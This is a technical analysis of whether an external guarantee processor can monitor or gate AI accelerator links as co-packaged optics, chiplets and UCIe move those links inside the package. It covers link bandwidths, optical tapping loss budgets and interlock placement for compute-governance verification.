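# Will co-packaged optics and chiplets leave room for an external security processor on AI accelerators?

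## What is external interposition, and which accelerator links could it use today?

AI accelerators are processors that do the arithmetic for neural networks. Data centres join thousands of them to train and run large models. Because only a few companies can make these chips, several proposals for governing AI focus on them. One proposal puts a second, much smaller processor next to the accelerator to check the data going in and out and, if the parties to an agreement want, block it. Outsiders could audit the small processor even if they weren't allowed to audit the accelerator.

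External interposition places the checking device on a link outside the accelerator's sealed housing, so that all traffic on the link either passes through the device or is copied to it. This requires a link that someone other than the chip maker can access. Chip makers are now moving their links inward by placing optical engines (components that convert between electrical signals and light) beside the chip and putting several small dies in one housing. How much room this leaves for an external device depends first on which links an accelerator has today and where they run.

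### The parts

A die is one piece of silicon with circuits printed on it. A package is the sealed component that goes onto a circuit board, and it can hold several dies. Lithography machines cannot print a die much larger than 800 square millimetres in one exposure, as valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2* explains, so a designer who wants a bigger chip has to join dies inside the package. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI accelerators (which it calls GPUs), does this in its current generation, Rubin. Each Rubin GPU has two compute dies of about the maximum size that exchange data over a very short internal link. NVIDIA reports that Rubin racks are already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and other providers.

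Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) dies sit around the compute dies, and each stack has a very wide connection at its base. The wires between memory and compute run through a silicon interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the dies and holds far finer wiring than a circuit board can. Some newer packages use small silicon bridges instead. Interposition means putting a device on a link, and is unrelated to the silicon interposer despite the similar name.

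Thousands of parallel wires fit inside a package but not outside it, so data on its way out passes through a SerDes, a circuit that turns wide on-chip data into a fast serial signal and back again at the other end. In Rubin, these circuits may already sit on their own dies. NVIDIA counts twelve chips in one Rubin GPU. Two are compute dies and eight are memory stacks, and valley.town identifies the other two as chiplets (small dies made to be combined with others in one package) that hold the outward links. This identification rests on a weak source, though it is consistent with NVIDIA's count.

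Three links lead out of the package. PCI Express (PCIe), an open standard found in nearly every server, is the host link, which connects the accelerator to the rest of the machine. NVLink-C2C is NVIDIA's own faster connection between accelerator and CPU. NVLink is the scale-up link, which lets the 72 GPUs of a rack work almost as one machine. It runs through switches, chips that forward each message to the right recipient. The accelerator uses a network card, or network interface controller (NIC), to reach the slower scale-out network beyond the rack, which runs on Ethernet or InfiniBand.

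### One piece of data, from cable to accelerator

Suppose a slice of a model's weights arrives from another rack over an optical cable. The cable enters the rack, then the server tray, and ends at the network card. The card removes the network headers and sends the weights over PCIe, across the circuit board and into the accelerator's package, with a SerDes on each side of the package boundary. The weights reach a die first, because the HBM stacks have no outside connection, and the die writes them into HBM across the package wiring. The card can do this by direct memory access (DMA), without involving the CPU.

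When a calculation needs the weights, they move from the memory stack to a compute die, and in Rubin perhaps from one compute die to the other, all within the package. If the result is needed on another accelerator, it goes through a SerDes again and leaves the package as an NVLink signal. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a copper network inside the rack, with the switches in their own tray. The signal travels over this network from a compute tray to the switch tray and back to a compute tray, then enters the second accelerator's package and its memory.

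### The guarantee processor, the enclosure and the interlock

The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) first set out the proposal for a device on this route. It called for a secure processor that determines compliance, and suggested an "accelerator interlock", which would require executable instructions to pass through that processor before the main chip could load them. It also required that no technically viable method, including sophisticated physical tampering, could bypass the check and leave the chip working.

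*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, developed this into a fuller design. The design centres on an auditable "guarantee processor" that monitors how the accelerator is used and checks or enforces agreed rules. It can sign a certificate that a training run stayed under some limit, which the developer can show without revealing the model. The processor can be small. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units in a Blackwell chip, the generation before Rubin, which takes roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing power. They suggest guarding against hidden backdoors by publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips, or by fitting three processors from different manufacturers and using the majority result.

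The arrangement is protected by a secure enclosure, a physical barrier that reveals tampering or disables the hardware when breached. To verify past use, the enclosure only needs to ensure that tampering leaves a trace an inspector will find. To enforce a promise about future use, it must make the accelerator useless before an intruder reaches the guarantee processor, because the owner could otherwise break the seal and keep using the hardware. One suggested method discharges large capacitors into the chip, and another permanently sets thousands of tiny one-way switches across the die.

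The barrier may surround one chip, a board, a tray or a whole rack. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they need not fit tightly around a particular chip, but they are harder to keep shut because every repair is an occasion to open them. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100 accelerators (NVIDIA's generation before Blackwell). Confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. An attacker who defeats a large enclosure also gains access to many accelerators.

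The interlock is a guarantee component on the accelerator's main data path, placed so that data cannot go around it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the guarantee processor as sitting between the AI chip and the rest of the world. Petrie and Aarne's main argument for the design is that an interlock in this position can treat the accelerator as a black box.

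An accelerator can only work on code and data that have reached it. If all of that comes through the interlock, the guarantee processor can refuse inputs and keep a record of them that doesn't depend on trusting the accelerator. Results must also leave through the interlock before anyone can use them. If the interlock encrypts them and the guarantee processor controls the keys, only approved accelerators can read them, so the guarantee processor can also identify which machines are working together. This matters because a single accelerator in a huge training run may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. None of this requires NVIDIA's circuit diagrams, and the same interlock could in principle work with a rival's chip.

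Treating the accelerator as a black box accounts for what crosses its boundary, but not for what happens inside. To check that a claimed calculation took place, Petrie and Aarne would have the guarantee processor read samples of the accelerator's memory by DMA and recompute them. Such a read goes through the accelerator's own circuits, so the check requires some trust in its internals, and they concede that a sophisticated owner might fake the answers. When they wrote, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which protects data in use from the machine's operator, also blocked DMA from third-party devices. The argument also depends on the guarantee processor covering every link into the accelerator, since a single unguarded one would leave the record of inputs incomplete.

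Petrie and Aarne list four places where an interlock could go:

1. as a block of circuitry on the accelerator's own die;
2. as a chiplet near that die;
3. as part of the HBM;
4. as a separate component that works as a network relay or switch.

Only the relay or switch counts as external interposition, because the other positions are inside the package, where building anything requires the chip maker or one of its suppliers. For a device that third parties could add to existing accelerators, Petrie and Aarne favour replacing or reprogramming the network card, which already sits between the server and the scale-out network.

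### How much traffic each link carries

An interlock has to keep up with its link, and links are much faster closer to the die. Petrie and Aarne illustrate this with the H100. NVIDIA lowered its figures for Rubin in September 2026 without an announcement, so many articles still print the old ones. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) reports that memory bandwidth went from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s) and NVLink from 3.6 to 3 TB/s. The PCIe figure below comes from Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem*, and the rest of the Rubin column from NVIDIA's product page. The last column is an inference from how the hardware is built.

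| Link | H100, per Petrie and Aarne | Rubin | What the figure counts | Medium | Can an outsider reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | about 3 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | Reads and writes together, each data wire once | Wiring inside the package | No |
| Scale-up (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 3 TB/s | Both directions | Copper on boards and across the rack | Physically, at connectors and switch tray; the protocol is NVIDIA's own |
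| CPU link (NVLink-C2C) | not in their comparison | 1.8 TB/s per CPU, which serves two GPUs | Both directions | Copper on the circuit board | Only by redesigning the board |
| Host link (PCIe, 16 lanes) | 128 GB/s | 256 GB/s | Both directions | Copper on boards, sometimes through slots | Yes, and the standard is open |
| Scale-out network, per GPU | not in their comparison | 450 GB/s | Both directions | Mainly optical cable | Yes |

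Vendors rarely make clear whether a bandwidth figure counts one direction or both, so a careless comparison can be wrong by a factor of two. Schilling (2026), in *Für Vera Rubin*, gives the H100's 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth as 18 links of 50 GB/s. He calls the Rubin figure bidirectional, so a Rubin GPU can send 1.5 TB/s and receive 1.5 TB/s at the same time. Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack-Scale AI Architecture* (2026) also calls the launch figure of 3.6 TB/s bidirectional. Chuanli11 (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72*, treats the 1.8 TB/s of NVLink-C2C the same way.

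PCIe can be worked out. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* makes NVLink-C2C seven times as fast as sixth-generation PCIe, and seven times 256 GB/s is close to 1.8 TB/s, so the 256 must also count both directions. The H100's 128 GB/s is the two-way figure for the generation before. (ServeTheHome's live report from the conference describes Rubin's host link as fifth-generation, which would halve the number. The other two agree on the sixth.)

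Memory works differently because each HBM data wire carries either a read or a write at any moment. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) reports eight stacks at 9.375 gigabits per second per wire, and TechRadar gives the standard width as 2,048 wires per stack. Multiplying the stacks, wires per stack and rate per wire, then dividing by eight bits per byte, gives exactly 19.2 TB/s, which counts each wire once.

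A device in line with a link has to handle traffic in both directions, so its load is the two-way total. Petrie and Aarne estimate that standard authenticated encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. At that rate, encrypting all of an H100's PCIe traffic would take roughly 0.5% of the chip's computing power, all its NVLink traffic 3%, and all its memory traffic 11%. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and purpose-built encryption circuits would be more efficient. But at 75 operations per byte, encrypting Rubin's 19.2 TB/s would take about 1.4 quadrillion operations per second, nearly three quarters of an H100's total 8-bit integer throughput.

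The gap between bandwidth inside the package and bandwidth on external links has also grown. From the H100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth rose about sixfold, NVLink a little more than threefold and PCIe twofold. The bandwidth available to a device on the host link fell from about one twenty-third of memory bandwidth on the H100 to one seventy-fifth on Rubin.

### The link that has already gone inside

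Before HBM, accelerators used separate memory chips soldered to the board around the processor, as many graphics cards still do, so every read and write crossed the package boundary on copper traces. Placing a device on those traces would have been awkward and slow, but someone could have done it by redesigning the board, without the processor maker's help. Designers moved the memory into the package to increase bandwidth. A Rubin GPU has more than 16,000 data wires to its memory, compared with 16 lanes on its PCIe link, and an ordinary circuit board has no room for that many wires.

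Packaging HBM with the compute die keeps inspectors out, although nobody did it for that purpose. To put a device between an HBM stack and the compute die, an outsider would have to open a finished package and rewire features far too fine for board-level tools. In practice, only the package designer and the memory suppliers can put a device there. A network card can still read the memory's contents by DMA, but the accelerator's own circuits fetch the data, and NVIDIA's software controls whether the card has access. The card also cannot block the compute die's own reads.

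### Reach, copy, gate

The history of HBM suggests asking of any current or planned link whether a party other than the chip maker can reach it, copy its traffic, and gate it. Gating means holding, altering or refusing traffic, and it requires a device in line with the link. For copying, a passive tap, which duplicates traffic without interrupting it, is enough on some links. Copies are sufficient for a verifier who only wants evidence of past use, but an agreement meant to prevent some activity requires gating.

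HBM fails at the first question. The scale-out network passes on every question because its cables are exposed, its protocols are public standards, and replacing the network card puts a device in line. Amazon was already fitting its own cards in NVIDIA's 72-GPU Blackwell racks when Petrie and Aarne wrote. The host link passes too, at least where a board leaves room for a device between the network card and the accelerator. A spare PCIe slot is a weaker position because it sits beside the main data path, so traffic between the network card and the accelerator would bypass a device there. Petrie and Aarne point out that the trays of those Blackwell racks have eight slots for drives, some possibly empty, and a guarantee processor plugged in there might still read memory by DMA.

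External interposition on NVLink is doubtful. Its signals leave the package and travel through connectors, so a third party can physically reach them. Copying them requires a receiver for a proprietary protocol running at 3 TB/s per GPU. Gating them requires inserting a device into a copper path with very little signal margin. Schilling discusses how connectors and cables limit signal quality at these speeds, and ServeTheHome reports that the Rubin rack has no retimers, which are chips that receive a weakened signal and retransmit it. A gate on NVLink would have to do a retimer's work and more, in a rack designed without a place for one. The switch tray is a more natural place for a gate, but the switch chip is NVIDIA's. NVLink-C2C looks harder still, since it runs between neighbouring packages on one board.

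Encryption may also make the copied traffic unreadable. NVIDIA describes a trusted execution environment (a protected mode with hardware encryption) that covers the whole Rubin rack. A tap without the keys would collect little from such traffic beyond its volume and timing, though a gate can still block traffic that it can't decrypt.

So an external device can interpose on the network today, and probably on the host link, but the black-box argument requires it to cover every path into the accelerator, and a Rubin GPU has three. Some network data may not reach the GPU over the PCIe host link, because the rack's network bandwidth works out to 450 GB/s per GPU and that link carries only 256 GB/s. Some of the difference may end at the CPUs, and the rest presumably passes through them to the GPUs over NVLink-C2C.

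One way to make "only" true again is to put the whole rack inside the enclosure. NVLink and NVLink-C2C then stay inside it, and devices at the edge handle the rack's 32.4 TB/s of network traffic instead of its 216 TB/s of NVLink traffic. These devices would also have to cover the separate network that connects the rack to storage and the internet, and the management network operators use to monitor the hardware. They would not record what the 72 accelerators send one another.

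## How do co-packaged optics change what can be put on a link?

NVLink is a poor place for an external device today, largely because it runs over copper. Copper also limits NVIDIA. Copper cables reach two metres at most at current speeds (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026, *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*), so a scale-up domain has to fit in one or two racks. Longer links need light, and the available designs differ mainly in how close to the chip they convert the electrical signal to light. Co-packaged optics (CPO) converts it inside the chip's own package, so a fibre replaces a wire that outsiders could reach.

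An optical engine converts electrical signals to light and back. To send data, a driver circuit feeds the electrical signal to a modulator, which imprints it on a laser beam. To receive data, a photodetector turns light into a faint current, and an amplifier strengthens it. Most designs use a pair of fibres, one for each direction.

### Four positions for the optical engine

Most optical engines today sit in a pluggable module, which slides into a cage at the front panel of a switch or server tray. The cage is typically 15 to 30 cm from the chip. The electrical signal crosses the circuit board, or a cable laid above it, and arrives so degraded that the module needs a digital signal processor to clean and retime it. In one common 800 Gb/s module, that processor uses nearly half the module's power.

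This is the most open of the designs. A technician can swap the module from the front without opening the box. Public standards cover its electrical, optical and mechanical interfaces, so modules from rival makers fit the same cage. A third party could presumably build one that also copies traffic. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026), a research note on verifying how data centres use AI chips, instead suggests putting a small device between the module and its socket to receive the electrical signal and send it on, though it describes this as speculative. In current racks, either device would monitor the network card's traffic, because the accelerator has no optical link of its own.

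Near-packaged optics move the engine onto a separate small substrate close to the chip's package. An electrical signal still leaves the package, but it crosses only a short stretch of copper. The term has several meanings. In Patel and colleagues' main definition, the engine sits in a socket and can be removed, while Lightmatter, a photonics company, plans a version with the engine soldered to the board. NVIDIA's Quantum-X Photonics switch is a borderline case. NVIDIA sells it as CPO, but each switch chip has six detachable sub-assemblies around it, each with three engines.

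Inserting a device into that short stretch of copper would undo much of the benefit of shortening it. Replacing the optical engine looks more practical. If the socket followed an open standard, a third party could supply an engine with a port that copies the link's traffic. This is an inference, and it depends on standards that are still being developed.

In the third design, the engine sits on the package substrate, the small multilayer board at the base of a package that connects the silicon's fine wiring to the circuit board's coarser wiring. The electrical signal travels at most a few tens of millimetres and never leaves the package. This saves a lot of energy. Patel and colleagues estimate that the engines and lasers in NVIDIA's Quantum-X switch use 4 to 5 watts per 800 Gb/s, compared with 16 to 17 watts for a pluggable module.

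The engines also become hard to replace. NVIDIA's Spectrum-X Photonics switch has 36 of them, including four spares, soldered to a substrate 110 mm square. A technician can still unplug the laser, the fibre at the front panel and, in some designs, the fibre where it meets the engine. Lightmatter claims to have the first detachable fibre connection for advanced AI chips, according to Counterpoint Research's *Lightmatter Joins NVLink Fusion Club*. Unplugging that fibre gives access to the light but not to the electrical signal behind it.

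The engine can move closer still, onto the silicon interposer that carries the compute dies. NVIDIA showed a prototype of this design, called Optics-on-Interposer, at the SEMICON West trade show in October 2026. Photonics Online's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Gen CPO Prototype With Optics On Silicon Interposer* reports that the signal travels through the interposer's much finer wiring instead of crossing the package substrate. The design is attractive because interposer connections are dense. Patel and colleagues put the best ones at about 10 terabits per second (Tb/s) per millimetre of chip edge, roughly 25 times their estimate for today's fast serial links. However, a larger interposer is expensive, and each added part is another chance for assembly to fail.

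Optics-on-Interposer is still in research, and NVIDIA has announced no product date. Liang (2026), in *Nvidia unveils OOI CPO prototype for post-2028 AI needs*, places demand for it after 2028. Moving the optics from the substrate to the interposer changes little for an outsider, since both are inside the sealed package.

| Position of the engine | Last electrical signal outside the package on this link | What a technician can still unplug |
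|---|---|---|
| Pluggable module | 15 to 30 cm of board trace or cable, ending at the contacts in the cage | The whole module and its fibre |
| Near-packaged | A short stretch of copper beside the package | The engine, if it has a socket; usually the laser; the fibre |
| On the package substrate | None | The laser; the fibre at the front panel and sometimes at the package |
| On the silicon interposer | None | Presumably the same as on the substrate |

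### Optics in the switch and optics in the accelerator

NVIDIA's CPO products so far are switches for the scale-out network. In these switches, CPO removes the copper between the switch chip and the front panel. The accelerator's route to the network doesn't change, so an interlock in the network card still works. The only place where an outsider can no longer add hardware is the module cage at the switch's end of the cable.

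A second arrangement uses fibre for part of the scale-up network. Semiconductor Engineering's *All AI Data Center Interconnects Will Be Optical Within 5 Years* describes a 576-GPU prototype, shown by NVIDIA, in which NVLink runs over copper within each rack and over fibre between racks. Each accelerator therefore keeps its external copper link. A verifier could copy the NVLink traffic on the fibres, but they don't carry data that stays within a rack.

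An accelerator's own external electrical link goes away only if the optics are in the accelerator's package. Broadcom, which designs switches and custom accelerators, presented an experimental package like this in 2024, with a logic die, two memory stacks and an optical engine. Ayar Labs and Alchip have proposed a larger one with two compute dies of the maximum printable size and eight optical engines. Scale-up data would leave these packages as light, with no connector or copper cable where someone could insert a device. These designs use optics for the scale-up link, so the PCIe link to the host would probably stay on copper, within an outsider's reach.

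### The external laser

Lasers are among the parts most likely to fail, and heat raises the risk. If a laser sat in the package next to a hot processor, replacing it could mean replacing the whole package. Most CPO designs therefore keep the laser in a separate module that plugs into the front panel, with its own fibre leading to the optical engine. NVIDIA's Quantum-X switch uses 18 laser modules for its 144 ports.

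The laser's fibre carries a steady beam with no data, because the light hasn't reached the modulator yet. In NVIDIA's engines, the modulator is a tiny ring beside the light's path. The ring draws off light of one wavelength, and a voltage shifts which wavelength that is, so switching the voltage dims and brightens the beam. The altered beam then leaves through a different fibre. Of the 24 fibres in Ayar Labs' second-generation engine, 16 carry data and eight bring in laser light. A tap on any of those eight would record only steady light, with no data.

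An inspector who controls the laser module could also stop the accelerator from sending over that link, because the engine has nothing to modulate without laser light. The accelerator could still receive, since incoming light comes from the laser at the far end. This use of the laser is an inference, but software control is already part of the design. Converge Digest's *Optical Compute Interconnect v1.0 Brings NRZ + DWDM to AI Scale-Up* (2026) lists remote laser management among the features of Optical Compute Interconnect (OCI), a specification for scale-up optics from a group whose founding members include NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

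### Copying from copper and from fibre

Nobody can passively split a copper link at these speeds. Cankaya puts the loss on a copper channel running at 224 Gb/s at up to 45 decibels (dB), which can leave about one part in 30,000 of the original power. A device that copies such a signal must receive it in full, correct the distortion and recover the bits. If it sits in line, it must then send a new signal on.

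A retimer already does this, and one of Cankaya's two options for copper is a retimer modified to also output a copy of the data. Standard retimers have no port for the copy, so a retimer maker would have to add one. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds (ns) of delay per hop, and he expects more at 224 Gb/s. His other option is to modify the switch chip, where the data already exists as plain bits. That would add no delay and take little die space, but only NVIDIA could do it for NVLink. Cankaya expects either option to need at least a year before manufacturing could start.

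Rubin makes it even harder to put a device on a copper link. Patel and colleagues report that Rubin's NVLink sends and receives over the same wires at the same time, which doubles the bandwidth without doubling the number of wires. Each end can subtract its own outgoing signal from what it receives, but a device in the middle would receive both signals at once. A retimer built for one-way lanes would presumably need a redesign to handle this.

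Fibre is much simpler to tap. An optical splitter is a piece of glass in which two light paths run so close together that some light crosses over. It needs no power and adds almost no delay. It also can't alter the traffic, which reassures an operator who may worry about an inspector tampering with a training run. Splitters work best with single-mode fibre, which OCI uses and which has a core so narrow that light can take only one path.

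Moving optics into the accelerator's package could make NVLink traffic easier to copy. Copying it from copper requires help from NVIDIA or a retimer maker, whereas an outsider can at least collect the light from a fibre. Whether they can read the data depends on how much light there is and how the data is spread out.

### What a splitter costs the link

Suppose a splitter sends 90% of the light onwards and 10% to the tap. The live link loses −10 × log₁₀(0.9), or 0.46 dB, and the tap's copy is 10 dB weaker than the original. Cankaya allows up to another 0.2 dB for imperfections in the splitter and 0.1 dB for two splices, which brings the live link's total loss to about 0.76 dB.

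An optical link works only if enough light reaches the receiver, so designers budget for losses. Converge Digest reports that OCI's budget supports links of about 500 metres, while typical links are under 100. If fibre loss alone sets that limit, a 100-metre link has 400 metres of fibre loss to spare, which is only 0.16 dB at the 0.4 dB per kilometre Cankaya assumes for single-mode fibre. A 90:10 splitter needs three to five times that margin.

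The rest would have to come from the allowance for connectors, or from margin the designers added on purpose. Lightmatter's *Wide and Parallel Wins* calls the link budget at these distances "forgiving", but Lightmatter sells such links and was not writing about splitters.

For an older pluggable module, NVIDIA's *MMS1W50-HM 200Gb/s QSFP56 FR4 Transceiver Product Specifications* puts the minimum usable launch power 4 dB above the receiver's sensitivity. Four connectors at 0.35 dB each and 100 metres of fibre would use 1.44 dB of that. The splitter would use another 0.76 dB, leaving 1.8 dB, slightly more than the 1.5 dB Cankaya requires to call a tap feasible. A splitter can therefore fit into a budget of about 4 dB, but a CPO link may not have that much, because this module runs at a lower speed and has a reach of kilometres.

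CPO designers have reason to leave little spare optical power on a link, because each extra decibel requires a stronger laser, which runs hotter and wears out sooner. The external laser's light already passes through extra connectors and the modulator before it carries any data, and Patel and colleagues estimate that each laser must deliver about 280 milliwatts to make up for the losses. Better couplings between fibre and chip could free some margin. ytyuted's *EP36. 解析 NVIDIA 次世代光學引擎* reports that a coupling from the chip manufacturer TSMC loses about 0.3 dB, while earlier ones of the same type lost more than 1.5 dB. If that figure holds in production, the saving would be larger than the loss from a splitter, but a designer might prefer to use it for a weaker laser.

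Average light levels can also be misleading, because Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres in which some links received far less light than most. He expects even 0.5 dB of extra loss to raise the failure rate across a fleet, and one brief interruption can disrupt a training job that uses thousands of accelerators. A 95:5 splitter would cause less loss on the live link, at 0.22 dB before the other losses, but it would give the tap half as much light.

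The tap's share of the light may be too weak to read. For a current 400 Gb/s module and a 90:10 splitter, Cankaya finds that a good receiver would get between 0.3 dB too little light and 2.7 dB more than it needs, depending on the transmitter. At twice the symbol rate, the best receiver he cites needs about three times as much light, so the same tap would fall 2 to 5 dB short. More sensitive detectors recover 5 to 8 dB. Optical amplifiers are another remedy but cost more.

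OCI looks easier to copy in this respect, assuming it launches about as much power on each wavelength as NVIDIA's CPO switches. It sends about 53 billion symbols per second on each wavelength and uses only two brightness levels. NVIDIA's switches send roughly twice as many symbols per second and use four levels, which are harder for a receiver to tell apart in weak light.

### How many fibres, and how many colours

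A single fibre can carry several streams of data at once if each uses a different wavelength, or colour, of light. This is called wavelength multiplexing. *A 256 Gb/s DWDM Optical I/O* (Mehta, Rekhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an optical link built by NVIDIA's researchers that carries 256 Gb/s on one fibre. According to Photonics Online, the link uses eight wavelengths of up to 32 Gb/s each.

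When NVIDIA launched Rubin, it promised each accelerator 1.8 TB/s (14.4 Tb/s) of NVLink bandwidth in each direction. At 256 Gb/s per fibre, one direction needs 57 fibres, or 47 at the lowered figure of 1.5 TB/s. If each fibre carries traffic one way, an accelerator needs 114 fibres at the launch figure, and a rack of 72 would have 8,208 data fibres, not counting any for laser light.

Other designs carry more data on each fibre. OCI uses four wavelengths in each direction on the same fibre, for 212.5 Gb/s each way. Lightmatter's design carries 16 wavelengths and 1.6 Tb/s per fibre, according to the company's own slides, *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, 2026). The last two columns below are calculated from these rates.

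| Design | Wavelengths per fibre | Rate per fibre | Fibres for 1.8 TB/s each way | Wavelengths a full tap must receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's research demonstration | 8 | 256 Gb/s | 114 | 912 |
| OCI, first generation | 4 each way | 212.5 Gb/s each way | 68 | 544 |
| Lightmatter | 16 | 1.6 Tb/s in total | 18 | 288 |

Lightwave's *Optical Scale-up consortium sets path for an open AI infrastructure specification* (2026) reports that OCI's planned second generation carries 400 Gb/s each way. That would reduce the fibre count to 36.

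A splitter copies all the wavelengths in a fibre together, so multiplexing reduces the number of splitters a tap needs. Behind each splitter, however, the tap needs a filter to separate the wavelengths and a receiver for each. Cankaya considers Google's links, which carry traffic both ways on one fibre, particularly hard to tap because both directions use the same wavelength, and separating them loses a lot of light. OCI gives each direction its own band, so an ordinary filter should be able to separate them. Its wavelength plan is public, so a tap builder wouldn't need NVIDIA's help to receive the light.

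Striping is a harder problem. To move one message quickly, a link may cut it into small pieces and send them over many wavelengths and fibres at once. NVIDIA's Quantum-X switch already spreads each port's data in a similar way, over four lanes that lead to four separate switch chips. A tap on one lane would capture a quarter of the port's traffic, in fragments.

To rebuild a striped message, the tap must copy every fibre in the group, align the streams in time, and put the pieces back in the sender's original order. Light takes about 5 ns to travel a metre of fibre, so a one-metre difference in length shifts a 32 Gb/s stream by about 160 bits. Ordinary receivers use the link's protocol to correct for such shifts. OCI standardises only the optical signal, so a tap on NVLink would still need NVIDIA's rules for interpreting the bits.

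Striping also interferes with sampling. Scale-up traffic is too heavy to store, so Cankaya proposes splitters on every monitored link and an optical switch that connects one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. The recorder captures whole blocks of data if the link is a single fibre, but if the accelerator stripes its data over 57 fibres, a sample from one fibre might hold a fifty-seventh of each block. The switch would then have to select the whole bundle, or the verifier would need to know the striping pattern well enough to check a fragment against a rerun of the calculation. Cankaya lists striping as an unresolved question.

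### Gating light

A passive splitter can't block messages, because the original arrives before the tap has finished reading its copy. A device that blocks some messages and passes others must terminate the fibre, convert the light into electrical signals, examine the data, and modulate the permitted messages onto new light at the right wavelengths. Selective blocking therefore brings back the electrical stage that CPO removed, but in a separate box with two sets of optics.

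The delay from a gate is significant but may be tolerable. *Driving Optical Interconnect Specs for AI* (2026), from OIF, an industry body that writes specifications for optical links, sets targets of under 5 ns and under 100 ns for the combined delay of sending and receiving on a scale-up link. A gate with electronics as slow as today's retimers would add about 60 ns, which is twelve times the stricter target but only as much as another 12 metres of fibre would add. The same document describes future links of 20 to 100 metres, which light takes 100 to 500 ns to cross. Inspection or encryption would add further delay.

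Power is a bigger obstacle. OIF's targets for the energy used to send and receive a bit, lasers included, are under 4 picojoules in the stricter class and under 12 in the other. A gate would use that energy again because it has to receive and resend every bit. With 14.4 Tb/s flowing each way, the conversion alone would take about 115 watts per accelerator at the stricter limit and 346 at the looser one. The gate would also need a receiver and a modulator for each of the hundreds of wavelengths in the table. If it failed, the accelerator would be cut off from the others.

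An inspector who only needs to cut a link can avoid all this. An optical switch can interrupt a fibre without reading the data, and shutting off the external laser stops the sender from transmitting. Either could be combined with a splitter, so that a tap reads a copy of the data and triggers the cut when it finds a violation. This combination is an inference from what the parts can do. It gives a weaker guarantee than an interlock because the cut stops only later data, and the data that triggered it has already reached the other accelerator.

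## What do UCIe, NVLink Fusion and UALink each do to the boundary?

An outsider who collects a link's signal needs the protocol to read it, whether the link runs over copper or fibre. The industry is changing protocols and package contents at the same time as the optics, mostly through UCIe, NVLink Fusion and UALink. UCIe is a published standard for links between dies in a package. NVLink Fusion is NVIDIA's commercial programme to supply other companies with the parts to connect their own chips to NVLink. UALink is a published protocol for links between packages, which its backers intend as an alternative to NVLink. An accelerator could use UCIe together with either of the others.

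### UCIe

Splitting a large chip into chiplets reduces the silicon lost to defects and lets designers make each die with the manufacturing process that suits it. Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) standardises the link between the dies so that chiplets from different suppliers can share a package. Its consortium of more than 140 companies released version 3.0 in August 2025. Electronic Design's *On-Package Chiplet Innovations with UCIe* treats 3.0 as the current version in 2026.

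*Introducing the UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2025), by the Intel engineer who chairs the UCIe consortium, describes three layers. The physical layer consists of the wires and the circuits that drive them. It tests the link at start-up, adjusts the timing and works around broken wires. Above it, the die-to-die adapter checks data for errors, requests resends and lets several protocols share the link. The protocol layer defines what the data means. Messages can follow PCIe, CXL (a related open protocol for sharing memory) or any other format the designers choose. A link can therefore comply fully with UCIe and still carry a private protocol, so an inspector can't rely much on compliance with the standard.

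UCIe comes in a version for ordinary package substrates and a denser one for silicon interposers and bridges. (A third version, for dies stacked on top of each other, has almost no wire at all.)

| | Standard package | Advanced package |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring between the dies | Package substrate | Silicon interposer or bridge |
| Maximum length | 25 mm | 2 mm |
| Spacing of the contacts under the die | 100 to 130 micrometres | 25 to 55 micrometres |
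| Bandwidth per millimetre of die edge, at the top speed | 370 GB/s | 2,634 GB/s |

If the bandwidth figures count both directions, all 3 TB/s of a Rubin GPU's NVLink traffic would fit through 1.1 mm of die edge in an advanced package, or about 8 mm in a standard one. For comparison, a square 800 mm² die has sides of about 28 mm.

Das Sharma notes that test probes can't touch the finest contacts, and that engineers debugging a finished package can't attach an analyser or an oscilloscope to the links inside. Some chiplets have no connection to the package's outer pins at all. UCIe 2.0 therefore defined a management and debug network that runs over the links themselves. Each link has a sideband, a slow channel for control messages, next to its main data lanes. The sideband carries 800 Mb/s in each direction, while a 16-lane standard link running at 32 Gb/s per lane carries 512 Gb/s. A chip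 maker using only the sideband could therefore export at most one part in 640 of the traffic. That might be enough for spot checks, but the chip maker would have to build the circuits that collect the samples.

Das Sharma's *UCIe 3.0 Specification* describes additions to this network. One chiplet, the "director", can fetch firmware from a memory chip outside the package and give every other chiplet the first piece of updatable code it runs. The sideband's maximum length grows from 25 to 100 mm, which is enough for the director to have its own wire to each chiplet. Management messages then no longer pass through neighbouring chiplets, which Das Sharma counts as a security benefit. He describes no encryption of the main data lanes, so their protection presumably comes from the protocol running over them or from the difficulty of opening a package.

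Chiplets also share pins for heat emergencies. Any chiplet can use one pin to slow down all the chiplets in its part of the package, and another to shut off the power supplies. The slow-down pin also responds to a signal from outside the package, so an external device could in principle use it to throttle an accelerator, though whoever controls the server's power supply can already do more.

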